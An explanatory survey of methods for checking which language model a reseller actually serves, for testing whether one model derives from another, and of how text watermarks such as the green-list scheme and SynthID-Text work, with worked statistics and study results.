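Many customers reach a model through a relay, a service that resells access to other companies' models. The customer sends a prompt and names the model they want, and the relay passes the prompt to a model it chooses and returns the answer. Wu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) that the relay also controls the model name and token count returned with the answer, so neither is independent evidence of which model ran. The customer therefore has only the text of the answer to judge by.

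A customer can send probes to try to find out which model is answering, or only to check that the service behaves like the model it advertises. The check is easier because the customer can compare the answers with those from the developer's official service.

### Why asking a model its name fails

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, although it was running on DeepSeek's own service. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports similar mistakes by older models. OpenChat 3.5 called itself ChatGPT, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B named DeepMind. Only a few of the models in that study gave their own name correctly, and only one gave its exact version.

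If a model's training data contain many answers in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT, the model is likely to call itself ChatGPT too, even if it is a different model. Even a correct name is weak evidence of which model is being served, because the operator's system prompt can supply any name.

A wrong answer can still help identify a model if it is consistent. Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, but the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly answered Phi, so the mistake distinguishes the two. Among questions about a model's identity, Pasquini and colleagues got the most useful answers from "Who created you?" Those answers depended less on the system prompt than answers to "What's your name?" did.

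### Choosing questions that distinguish models

LLMmap uses a fixed set of eight questions. A good question for this purpose has two properties. Different models answer it differently, and a single model answers it in much the same way whatever its system prompt and sampling settings. If d measures the difference between two answers, the average of

d(answer from model v, answer from model v′)

should be large, and the average of

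d(answer from v under settings s, answer from v under settings s′)

should be small.

Requests that a model should refuse often help identify it, because each developer's models refuse in their own words and a system prompt seldom changes the refusal. Pasquini and colleagues also tried ethical questions, questions about the model's training and sentences that mix languages. Some questions, such as random strings of letters, revealed little alone but raised accuracy when combined with others. An automated search selected eight complementary questions from about 50 candidates.

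A small neural network then takes embeddings of the eight questions and answers as input and predicts which model is being served. The researchers trained it on simulated services, which combined 42 models with varied system prompts and sampling settings. In a closed-set test, it identified the right model more than 95% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

Li and colleagues argue that fixed questions work less well on specialised services. A medical assistant may refuse a question about code, and a long system prompt may influence the answer more than the question does. Their method, AdaptPrint, has a language model write questions on the service's own subject. It puts each question to every candidate model, has the candidates continue the service's answer, and asks follow-up questions about that answer. The candidate whose responses are most similar to the service's is the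 best match.

AdaptPrint starts from the service's answers because they carry information about the model regardless of the hidden instructions. In a preliminary test with four small models, each generally assigned higher probabilities to its own earlier answers than to the other models' answers. With 27 candidate models and 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint's first choice was right 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points above the baseline method, and its top three included the right model 90.3% of the time. LLMmap's 95% comes from tests on different models and system prompts, so it isn't directly comparable with AdaptPrint's 80.6%.

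### Testing whether two sets of answers match

A customer who only wants to check an advertised model doesn't need a list of candidates. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a set of answers from the service with a set from a trusted copy of the model. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q),

where S(P, P) is the average similarity between two of the trusted copy's answers to the same prompt, S(Q, Q) is the same average for the service, and S(P, Q) is the average similarity between one answer from each. They measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token.

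Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and an answer from the copy and one from the service match at 10. The MMD is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the service ran the same model as the trusted copy with the same settings, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. The test uses the gap between intra-model and inter-model similarity.

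Even two sets of answers from one model differ slightly by chance. To find out how much, the researcher can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, recalculate the MMD, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference this large would arise less than one time in 20 if both sets came from the same source.

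Gao and colleagues first applied the test to models they had altered by adding a watermark or by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. In a separate experiment, it detected every replacement of one model by another, except within the Llama family, where detection fell to about 75% for some pairs.

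Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. A service can fail to match without having substituted another model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were like the original's with less variety, which a change in settings could also produce.

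### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Comparing long answers uses many tokens. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, instead asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten simple requests, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or a coin flip. Each request came in four languages (English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic), making 40 questions. Most models answered each question 30 times, and expensive ones 15 times. A model's fingerprint is its set of 40 answer distributions. The survey cost $34.44.

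To compare two distributions P and Q, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where M is the average of P and Q and the logarithms are to base 2. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

In Bruckner's data, GPT-4o spread its random numbers over 42, 37 and 57, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. As a simplified version, suppose that Model A answers 42 half the time, 37 in 30% of cases and 57 in 20%, and that Model B always answers 42. The average distribution M gives these numbers probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Then

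KL(A ‖ M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.10) ≈ 0.208,

KL(B ‖ M) = log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415,

and the divergence is half their sum, or about 0.31. For comparison, the median divergence on a single question was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

The two models have the same favourite number, so comparing favourites alone would not distinguish them. A single answer of 42 favours B by only 2 to 1, but ten in a row favour B by about 1,000 to 1, and one answer of 37 rules B out. Even models that almost always agree can be distinguishable, which matters because the One-Word Census found that models often share a favourite. If two models both answer "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, but one otherwise says "pine" and the other "maple", the divergence between them is only 0.05. Fifty answers from either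 model would still have a 92% chance of including at least one "pine" or "maple", which would identify the model.

Bruckner checks a service's claim about its model by averaging the divergence over the questions and rejecting the claim if the average exceeds a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the test is as likely to accept a substitute as to reject a genuine model.

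| Questions used | Approximate queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Whether an error rate of 7.3% is good enough depends on how common substitution is. If 100 of 1,000 services had swapped their model, the full set of questions would flag about 93 of them and about 66 of the 900 honest services, so 58% of the flags would be correct. With 120 queries, slightly fewer than half of the flags would be correct.

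Honest services may also differ from one another more than this test allows for. Bruckner estimated the error rates by comparing two halves of answers collected from the same mix of providers. When the answers came instead from two providers that claimed to serve the same model, the median divergence rose from 0.140 to 0.227, and ten of 34 such pairs diverged as much as some pairs of different models. Quantisation or an update could explain this even if no provider had substituted another model. Bruckner also left out models that always reason before answering, including some flagship models, because reasoning changes the distribution of answers.

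An unexpectedly close match between two differently named models may point to a hidden relationship. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, had a divergence of 0.141 from one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, about the same as the divergence between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner doesn't treat this as proof of fraud, and showing that one model was derived from another takes separate tests.

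*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar questions but calculates an approximate p-value for the whole service. The method calculates a p-value, p, for each question, then averages tan((0.5 − p)π) over the questions. This function grows very quickly as p approaches zero, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If one p-value is 0.001 and four are 0.5, the average is 63.7, which corresponds to an overall p-value of 0.005.

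Miao and colleagues report that five questions and 250 requests gave high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. Each check cost less than five cents for the four models they priced. Changes to a service's configuration could also cause a rejection when the model was the same, and even minor changes did this for some models.

The same answer distributions can show whether a service uses another model for only some requests. If a share π of the answers comes from the other model, the service's distribution is a mixture, like that of a student trained on two sources. Suppose the service advertises Model A from the example above but answers 42 60% of the time. If the rest of its answers fit a mixture of A and B, then 0.5 × (1 − π) + π = 0.6, so B supplies about 20% of the answers. Miao and colleagues estimate π this way in simulations. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026)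 describes IRIS, a related method that estimates the share and identifies the other model.

### How conversation history changes a fingerprint

These methods usually collect their reference answers in new conversations. In a longer conversation, the earlier messages also affect the model's style. Tian tested this effect with eight-turn conversations in which one model wrote the first four replies and another wrote the rest. Tian then ran a classifier on the fifth reply, with a threshold meant to flag about 5% of the first model's own replies.

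When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the classifier recognised that the reply wasn't Sonnet's 72% of the time, compared with 97% when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, detection fell from 87% to 54%. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first four replies, detection of DeepSeek fell only from 98% to 92%.

Further experiments suggest that the second model imitates the style of the earlier replies, not just their content. When another model reworded the earlier replies but kept their meaning, the second model shifted much less towards the first. When the rewording was in a third model's style, the second model shifted towards that third model instead. Direct copying doesn't explain the effect, since only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies came from the earlier text.

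The second model keeps many of its own habits, or detection would have fallen to about 5%. But a classifier built on the assumption that a model's fingerprint is fixed will attribute some of the conversation's style to the model.

Conversation history can also make a model appear to be a different one. Tian asked nine models short random-choice questions, each in the middle of its own long conversation, and compared the answers with those from new conversations. At a threshold meant to wrongly flag 5% of genuine models, the test flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of cases and Gemma 3 27B in all of them. When asked for a random digit, Gemma chose 3 in 94% of cases in new conversations, but 7 in 77% of cases in long ones.

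Model Equality Testing had the same problem. When the reference answers came from new conversations, it rejected the genuine model in 55–100% of repetitions, depending on the model. The test correctly detected that the two sets of answers had different distributions, but the conversation caused the difference.

### Comparing answers to the same conversation

Tian's solution, LINEUP, collects the reference answers from the same conversation. The investigator sends the full history to the developer's official service four times to get four new replies. A classifier scores these and the reply being tested by how much each resembles the advertised model's writing, and LINEUP ranks the five scores. If the service being tested used the advertised model with the same settings, its reply is equally likely to have any of the five ranks.

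The test turns the rank into a number u between 0 and 1. The lowest rank gives a random value between 0 and 0.2, the next gives one between 0.2 and 0.4, and so on. For a genuine model, u is equally likely to take any value in the full range. A very low u is therefore suspicious, but even a reply that always ranked last would have a u below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. One reply is thus weak evidence, and LINEUP combines several by calculating

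−2 × Σ ln u.

For four replies, the combined statistic for a genuine model exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. Four p-values of 0.1 would give 18.4 and lead to a rejection. P-values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 would give 13.0, which is below the threshold.

Tian fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data, then tested Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol against three substitutes each. After four replies, LINEUP rejected the genuine model in 5.6% of conversations and detected the substitute in 81%. The 16 reference replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

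The rank test builds on *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, whose method needs a copy of the model on the investigator's computer. LINEUP needs only access to the official service, so it also works for models whose weights are secret.

LINEUP's main advantage is that it needs no threshold fitted to earlier conversations. An ordinary classifier was nearly as good, detecting 77% of substitutes, when Tian set its threshold using recent conversations with the genuine model under the same settings, but investigators rarely have such data. LINEUP's reference replies also have to be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test rejected three of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations. The trial covered only two advertised models, both on low reasoning effort, and the user's messages were scripted.

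### How often resellers' services differ from the original

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, their term for relays that sell access to restricted models without disclosing its source. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three popular services, for 24 combinations. LLMmap, with an updated list of models, identified a model other than the one advertised in 11 of the 24 (45.83%).

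The researchers tested LLMmap on six services of their own, three of which ran a different model from the one they claimed. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. A 3% error rate would produce fewer than one false alarm on average among 24 combinations, so most of the 11 that failed probably behaved differently from the official models. But the test doesn't show how often an honest relay with unusual settings would fail, and three popular services can't represent the whole market.

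The model names LLMmap gave are less reliable. On two services offering GPT-5, it identified the model as GLM-4 9B, a small open model. Yet those services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test, while Qwen2.5 7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4 9B, scored 3.33%. The services were probably running a model missing from LLMmap's list, or GPT-5 itself in an unusual configuration.

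Correctly identifying the model doesn't guarantee the same performance either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three relay services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have limited the model's reasoning to save money.

In a study published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold one or both of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they asked 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. In the first round, nine relays had significantly different accuracy from the official service on at least one model. Seven of the nine were among the ten cheaper relays, though the difference between price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the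 researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine still differed, and so did two others.

Some gaps were large. On one relay, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% on the official service. But accuracy can fall for reasons other than substitution. In an early trial, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusing to answer. Five of the six relays that differed in both rounds also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for the same request. Hidden instructions could explain both the extra tokens and the wrong answers, although the token counts could also be false.

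The test can also miss substitutions. In simulations where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied half of the answers sold as Astra's, the test raised a flag 77.7% of the time. Wu and colleagues also didn't choose the relays at random. The nine flags therefore show that a customer can't assume a relay will match the official service, but not how often relays substitute one model for another.

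## How a model's descent from another is tested

A model can descend from another in two ways. A developer who fine-tunes, merges, prunes or quantises an existing model starts from its weights, and the new model keeps many of them in altered form. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers and need not share any weights with it. Some models have an ancestor of each kind. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tests, among other models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and then learned from the answers of DeepSeek's R1.

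Some tests need a copy of the suspect model so that an investigator can examine its weights or the values it computes, while others need only its answers. All rely on a fingerprint that survives modification but doesn't appear in independently trained models.

### Comparing weights and internal values

The simplest test computes the cosine similarity between two models' corresponding weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.906 for related models and 0.034 for unrelated ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the test identified 91.7% of the related pairs and labeled no unrelated pairs as related, but it nearly always failed on models that had parts of their network pruned. Someone who copies a model can also evade the test by reordering its neurons, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers.

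Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, instead use the way a model represents requests that it should refuse. They give it a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the vector that each layer computes at the last token of each prompt. For each layer they average the vectors in each set, giving μ_harmful and μ_harmless, and calculate the refusal vector

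r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

The fingerprint is the average of r over the middle layers, rescaled to length one. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their fingerprints.

Quantised copies scored at least 0.97 against their originals, and merged models scored between 0.67 and 0.79. Independently trained models averaged below 0.01 against each other. In one test, the method matched all 76 derivatives to the right one of six families. More drastic changes weakened the fingerprint. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored only about 0.3 against other Llama derivatives, and models whose safety training had been deliberately broken scored about 0.5.

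DeepSeek's R1 distillation of Llama 8B scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against most of the other Llama derivatives. Xu and Sheng attribute the drop to distillation, which they say passes on knowledge without preserving the original weights. However, this model started from Llama's weights, so the result shows that the fingerprint partly survives heavy retraining, not that a student acquires it from a teacher's text.

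Independently trained models score near zero partly because they arrange their internal dimensions differently, so even the same concept points in a different direction in each. This protects independent developers from false accusations of copying, but a copier who reordered the dimensions would probably escape detection. Xu and Sheng didn't test such a copy.

### Comparing answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, because models that word their answers differently can still be compared by the options they choose. All the questions for which a model picks a given option form what the paper calls a decision region. A derived model should keep most of its parent's regions.

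To build one kind of fingerprint, researchers give the source model 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of knowledge, rotating the four options so that each appears in every position. They keep the questions on which the model picks the same option regardless of order and prefers it by a wide margin. They then discard the questions it answers correctly, since other good models would too, and those on which it makes a mistake that an unrelated model often shares. The best 40 remaining questions become the fingerprint. The suspect model answers each in all four orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source model's choices.

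Selected questions distinguish a model's descendants from separately trained models much better than random questions do. Qwen2.5 7B chose the same option as its instruction-tuned version for 32 of 40 random questions, and the same option as the separately trained Qwen3 1.7B for 21. With 40 selected questions, it matched the instruction-tuned version on 39 and Qwen3 1.7B on 10, the number expected from random guessing.

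Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. A randomly chosen related pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 96.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.967). With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones. It found 93.5% in a second test that varied the system prompts and sampling settings.

As with tests for substituted services, even a 1% error rate can produce more false accusations than true ones if copies are rare. Stemma also needs the source model's token probabilities, so the investigator must usually own the source model or have its weights. A copier who guessed which questions Stemma used could retrain the suspect model to answer them differently.

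Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, need only answers from both models. They use four coding prompts and four misspelled versions of each, made by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. Each model answers every version ten times. For each misspelling i, they subtract the average embedding of the answers to the original prompt from the average for the misspelled one, then scale the difference to length one. This gives 16 changes, rᵢ, for the source S and 16 for the target T. The score is

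τ = (1/16) × Σ (rᵢ(S) − r̄(S)) · (rᵢ(T) − r̄(T)),

where r̄ is the average of a model's 16 changes. Subtracting it removes the model's general reaction to misspelling, so that the score depends on whether both models react in the same way to each particular one.

On LeaFBench, a benchmark with 13 source models and 149 targets, SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776 and found 40.3% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. REEF, an older method that compares internal values, found 63.4%. When Han and colleagues shuffled the target's changes so they no longer corresponded to the source's, SetPrint's AUC fell to 0.494, about chance level.

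The SetPrint and Stemma figures come from different benchmarks, but both teams also tested an earlier method, ZeroPrint. Its AUC was 0.617 on Stemma's benchmark and about 0.72 on SetPrint's benchmark, LeaFBench, so an easier benchmark probably doesn't explain Stemma's lead. Access to the source model's probabilities may explain some of it.

### Naming the teacher of a distilled model

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 (the students) on the outputs of five larger models (the teachers), then tried to identify each student's teacher. Comparing the students' texts with the teachers' was barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.52. Choosing the teacher model for which the student's text was most predictable was also unreliable.

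Sentence structure worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and found the 50 most common four-part sequences, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition ("a simple method for"). A classifier using only these patterns identified the right teacher with 51% to 71% accuracy across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table.) Short word sequences did nearly as well on four of the seven datasets, so grammar has only a modest advantage over wording.

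In July 2026, Rawat, Chen and colleagues, in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, proposed comparing the student with an earlier version of itself, such as its base model. For each answer y from a candidate teacher, they calculate

gain = ℓ_reference(y) − ℓ_student(y),

where ℓ is the average of −ln p per token. The gain measures how much more predictable the candidate's answers became between the earlier version and the student.

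Suppose the base model's loss is 1.3 nats per token on Teacher A's answers and 0.8 on Teacher B's, while the student's loss is 0.9 on A's and 0.7 on B's. The student predicts B's answers better than A's, but so did the base model, perhaps because B writes simply. The student's loss is lower than the base model's by 0.4 on A's answers and by 0.1 on B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained. For two of the three teachers, using the student's likelihood alone never gave the right answer. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven publicly released students. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. Accuracy fell to two students out of four when the teacher had unusual instructions, but rose to three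 when the researchers added examples of the student's own answers to the prompts.

These results assume that the true teacher is on the list. To decide whether any listed teacher was used, Rawat and colleagues checked whether the best candidate's average gain exceeded the runner-up's by more than a threshold. They removed the true teacher from the list in half the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

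| Threshold fitted on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own students | The same students | 85.5% |
| The researchers' own students | Public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% |
| Other public students of DeepSeek-R1 | Public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 92.9% |
| Students of two teachers | Students of a third teacher | 60.5% |

A threshold fitted on one teacher's students therefore works poorly on another's. When the true teacher was not among the candidates and the threshold had been fitted on other teachers' students, the method identified the wrong model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students, even though it required a statistically significant result on two sets of prompts.

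Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues used R1's final answers without the reasoning that precedes them, accuracy on the public students fell to zero. Many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the method may fail on some of the teachers most often named in distillation disputes.

All of these experiments either gave each student one main teacher or assumed it had one, but real students often have several. Ai2's Olmo 3 Think models learned from both QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Rawat and colleagues' results suggest that QwQ-32B may have learned from R1. If one model writes the training answers and another rewords them, nobody knows which of the two the method would identify as the teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues also warn that teachers trained on the same data may leave the same traces.

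### Why unrelated models can look related

TokenPrint shows how much similarity can arise without descent. Wu and colleagues gave 32 models 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens, read from a layer near the end of the network. The overlap between two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share 10 tokens have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. To correct for tokens that are common whatever the prompt, they also compared the models' lists for different prompts and subtracted that overlap.

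| Relationship | Pairs | Overlap | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| R1 distillation and the base model it started from | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes of model from one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None on record | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared data but no weights overlapped slightly more than models that had inherited weights. There are only three pairs of each kind, and the R1 distillations had been heavily retrained. Qwen2.5 32B and its ordinary instruction-tuned version had an overlap of 0.81, so lighter fine-tuning is still easy to recognise. But no threshold on this score could identify all the distillations without also flagging some independent models.

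Wu and colleagues therefore recommend ranking candidate base models instead of relying on a single score. For each of five R1 distillations, the true base model ranked in the top two of 33 candidates, but it ranked first for only one.

REEF has a more serious problem. It treats a similarity of 0.5 or more between two models' internal representations as a sign of descent. When Tang and colleagues tested it on 672 pairs of unrelated models, the average similarity was 0.728 and every pair exceeded the threshold.

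Part of the cause is a bias in REEF's similarity measure, which gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976. Correcting the bias reduced that score to 0.001, but seven unrelated base models still averaged 0.69. The same networks with random weights averaged 0.46, so training had made them more alike. Tang and colleagues suggest that similar data and objectives are responsible. Their results show that similarity between unrelated models is high, but not whether it has risen from year to year.

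If the average score of unrelated models rises, a fixed threshold will produce more false accusations. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.50 would flag 2.3% of these models. If the average rose to 0.45, the same threshold would flag 16%.

### The Solar Open dispute

A missing baseline was the main issue in a public dispute in South Korea. On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a similarity of 96.8% in parts of the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale values inside the network. If Ko was right, Upstage had broken the rules of a government project that required models to be built from scratch.

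Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains why such a figure can mislead. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive in many models, often between 0 and 1, so their vectors point in roughly the same direction whatever their origin. For two independent sets of weights with average m and standard deviation s, the expected cosine is about

m² / (m² + s²).

An average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05 give a similarity of 0.25/0.2525, or 0.99. In its revised analysis, Sionic AI accepts that its original similarity of 0.99 needed to be compared with those of other pairs of models.

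Upstage answered the accusation at a public session on 2 January, where it disclosed the model's training records. Digital Today reported that Ko's side had also pointed to shared code, which Upstage said came from an open-source library. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute had ended by 6 January with a public apology and technical verification.

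### Calibration and provenance sets

The usual remedy is to score many models known to be unrelated and set the threshold so that it flags only, say, 1% of them. With a threshold of 0.5, REEF flagged every unrelated pair in Tang and colleagues' test. But on LeaFBench, with a threshold chosen to flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs, it still found 63.4% of related pairs. The calibration models have to resemble the suspect in age, size and training data, or the threshold will be too low.

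A better fingerprint can also widen the gap between related and unrelated models. Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how strongly each layer changes a model's internal values rather than comparing the values themselves. Unrelated pairs scored 0.248 on average, and a threshold of 0.5 separated all 98 related pairs from all 672 unrelated ones. The test covered only seven model families, so the threshold would need checking on others.

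Even if each comparison is calibrated separately, the chance of at least one false match grows with the number of candidates. If a test has a 1% chance of falsely matching each of 50 unrelated candidates, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test all the candidates together. They measure each candidate's distance from the suspect model on many prompts, for example by whether the two predict the same next token. To test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all were equally distant, they shuffle the distances among the candidates within each prompt and recalculate the result 1,000 times. If at most 5% of the shuffles produce a candidate that stands out as much, they move the closest candidate into the provenance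 set and repeat the test on the rest until no remaining candidate stands out.

With enough prompts, the set has at least a 95% chance of containing every true ancestor on the list. When two of the 50 candidates were ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. In a separate test where half of the cases had no true parent on the list, the method detected derived models with precision and recall both above 97%.

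The 95% guarantee limits how often the method misses a true ancestor but not how often it names an unrelated model as one, so a set containing every candidate would satisfy it. Qiu and colleagues prove separately that, given enough prompts, the method will find exactly the true ancestors if all of them are closer to the suspect than any unrelated model is. TokenPrint's results show that this condition can fail when independent models share training data. The benchmark drew its unrelated candidates at random, so it would have included few such cases.

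Qiu and colleagues also propose using the first test's p-value as evidence that a model is not derived from any candidate. The p-value averaged above 0.85 when the candidates included no ancestor and was close to zero when they included one. But a high value means only that no candidate stood out, which would also happen if the true parent was missing from the candidates. A developer accused of copying can offer stronger evidence by disclosing training records, as Upstage did.

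## Watermarks and implanted signatures

A watermark doesn't depend on how similar unrelated models are. Text written without the secret key matches the signal only by chance, at a rate anyone can calculate. Two identical copies of a model have the same fingerprint, but if they run with different keys, someone who holds both keys can tell their texts apart.

### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list. The split looks random, but the same key and previous token always produce the same one. The software then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token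 over a red one by e^δ. The next token is then drawn as usual.

To look for the mark, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. They don't need the model itself. In a text of T tokens written without the key, about γT should be green. If g tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens. If 130 are green, then

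z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2.

About 1 in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their detection threshold at z = 4, which wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

In their experiment, with δ = 2, marked texts of 200 tokens had 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test detected 98.4% of them. It missed mainly predictable texts, such as passages the model had memorised. It missed none of the three quarters of texts with the most freedom of word choice. The model was OPT-1.3B, a base model, so a post-trained chatbot may be harder to mark.

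The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes the name 30 times would produce 30 green tokens from one coincidence. The usual remedy is to count each repeated sequence only once.

### SynthID-Text and its current use

The green-list method raises the probability of some words above what the model assigned. Other methods keep the model's probabilities and replace only the random draw. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) summarises one of these, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, as a tournament in which the software draws many candidate tokens and pits them against one another.

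In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities. The key and the preceding words give every token a score of 0 or 1, the higher score wins, and a random draw settles ties. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as the model intended. But if the candidates are different tokens, the winner's average score is 0.75, whereas an unmarked token's is 0.5. If C is the chance that both candidates are the same token, the average score is

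0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − C).

Someone with the key can detect the excess over 0.5 in a long enough text. The full system runs several rounds to strengthen the signal.

Google has marked Gemini's text this way since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of the same method. Anthropic's support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists 19 Claude models that now carry the watermark, which applies worldwide. OpenAI's own system, textGrain, covers eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and API customers anywhere can opt in, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026).

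Few people can check for these marks. Anthropic gives detector access to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) notes that labs guard their detectors and keys closely. One reason is that anyone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. Google released its SynthID detector worldwide in October, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a tool for images and videos.

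### What a mark can name

A watermark links a text to whoever holds the key. Anthropic can use its key to show that Claude was probably involved in a text, but a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote it, and the key can't detect another company's mark. According to Anthropic, the result applies to Claude in general, so a customer who had paid a relay for Claude Opus could not use it to rule out that the relay had used a cheaper Claude model. The mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

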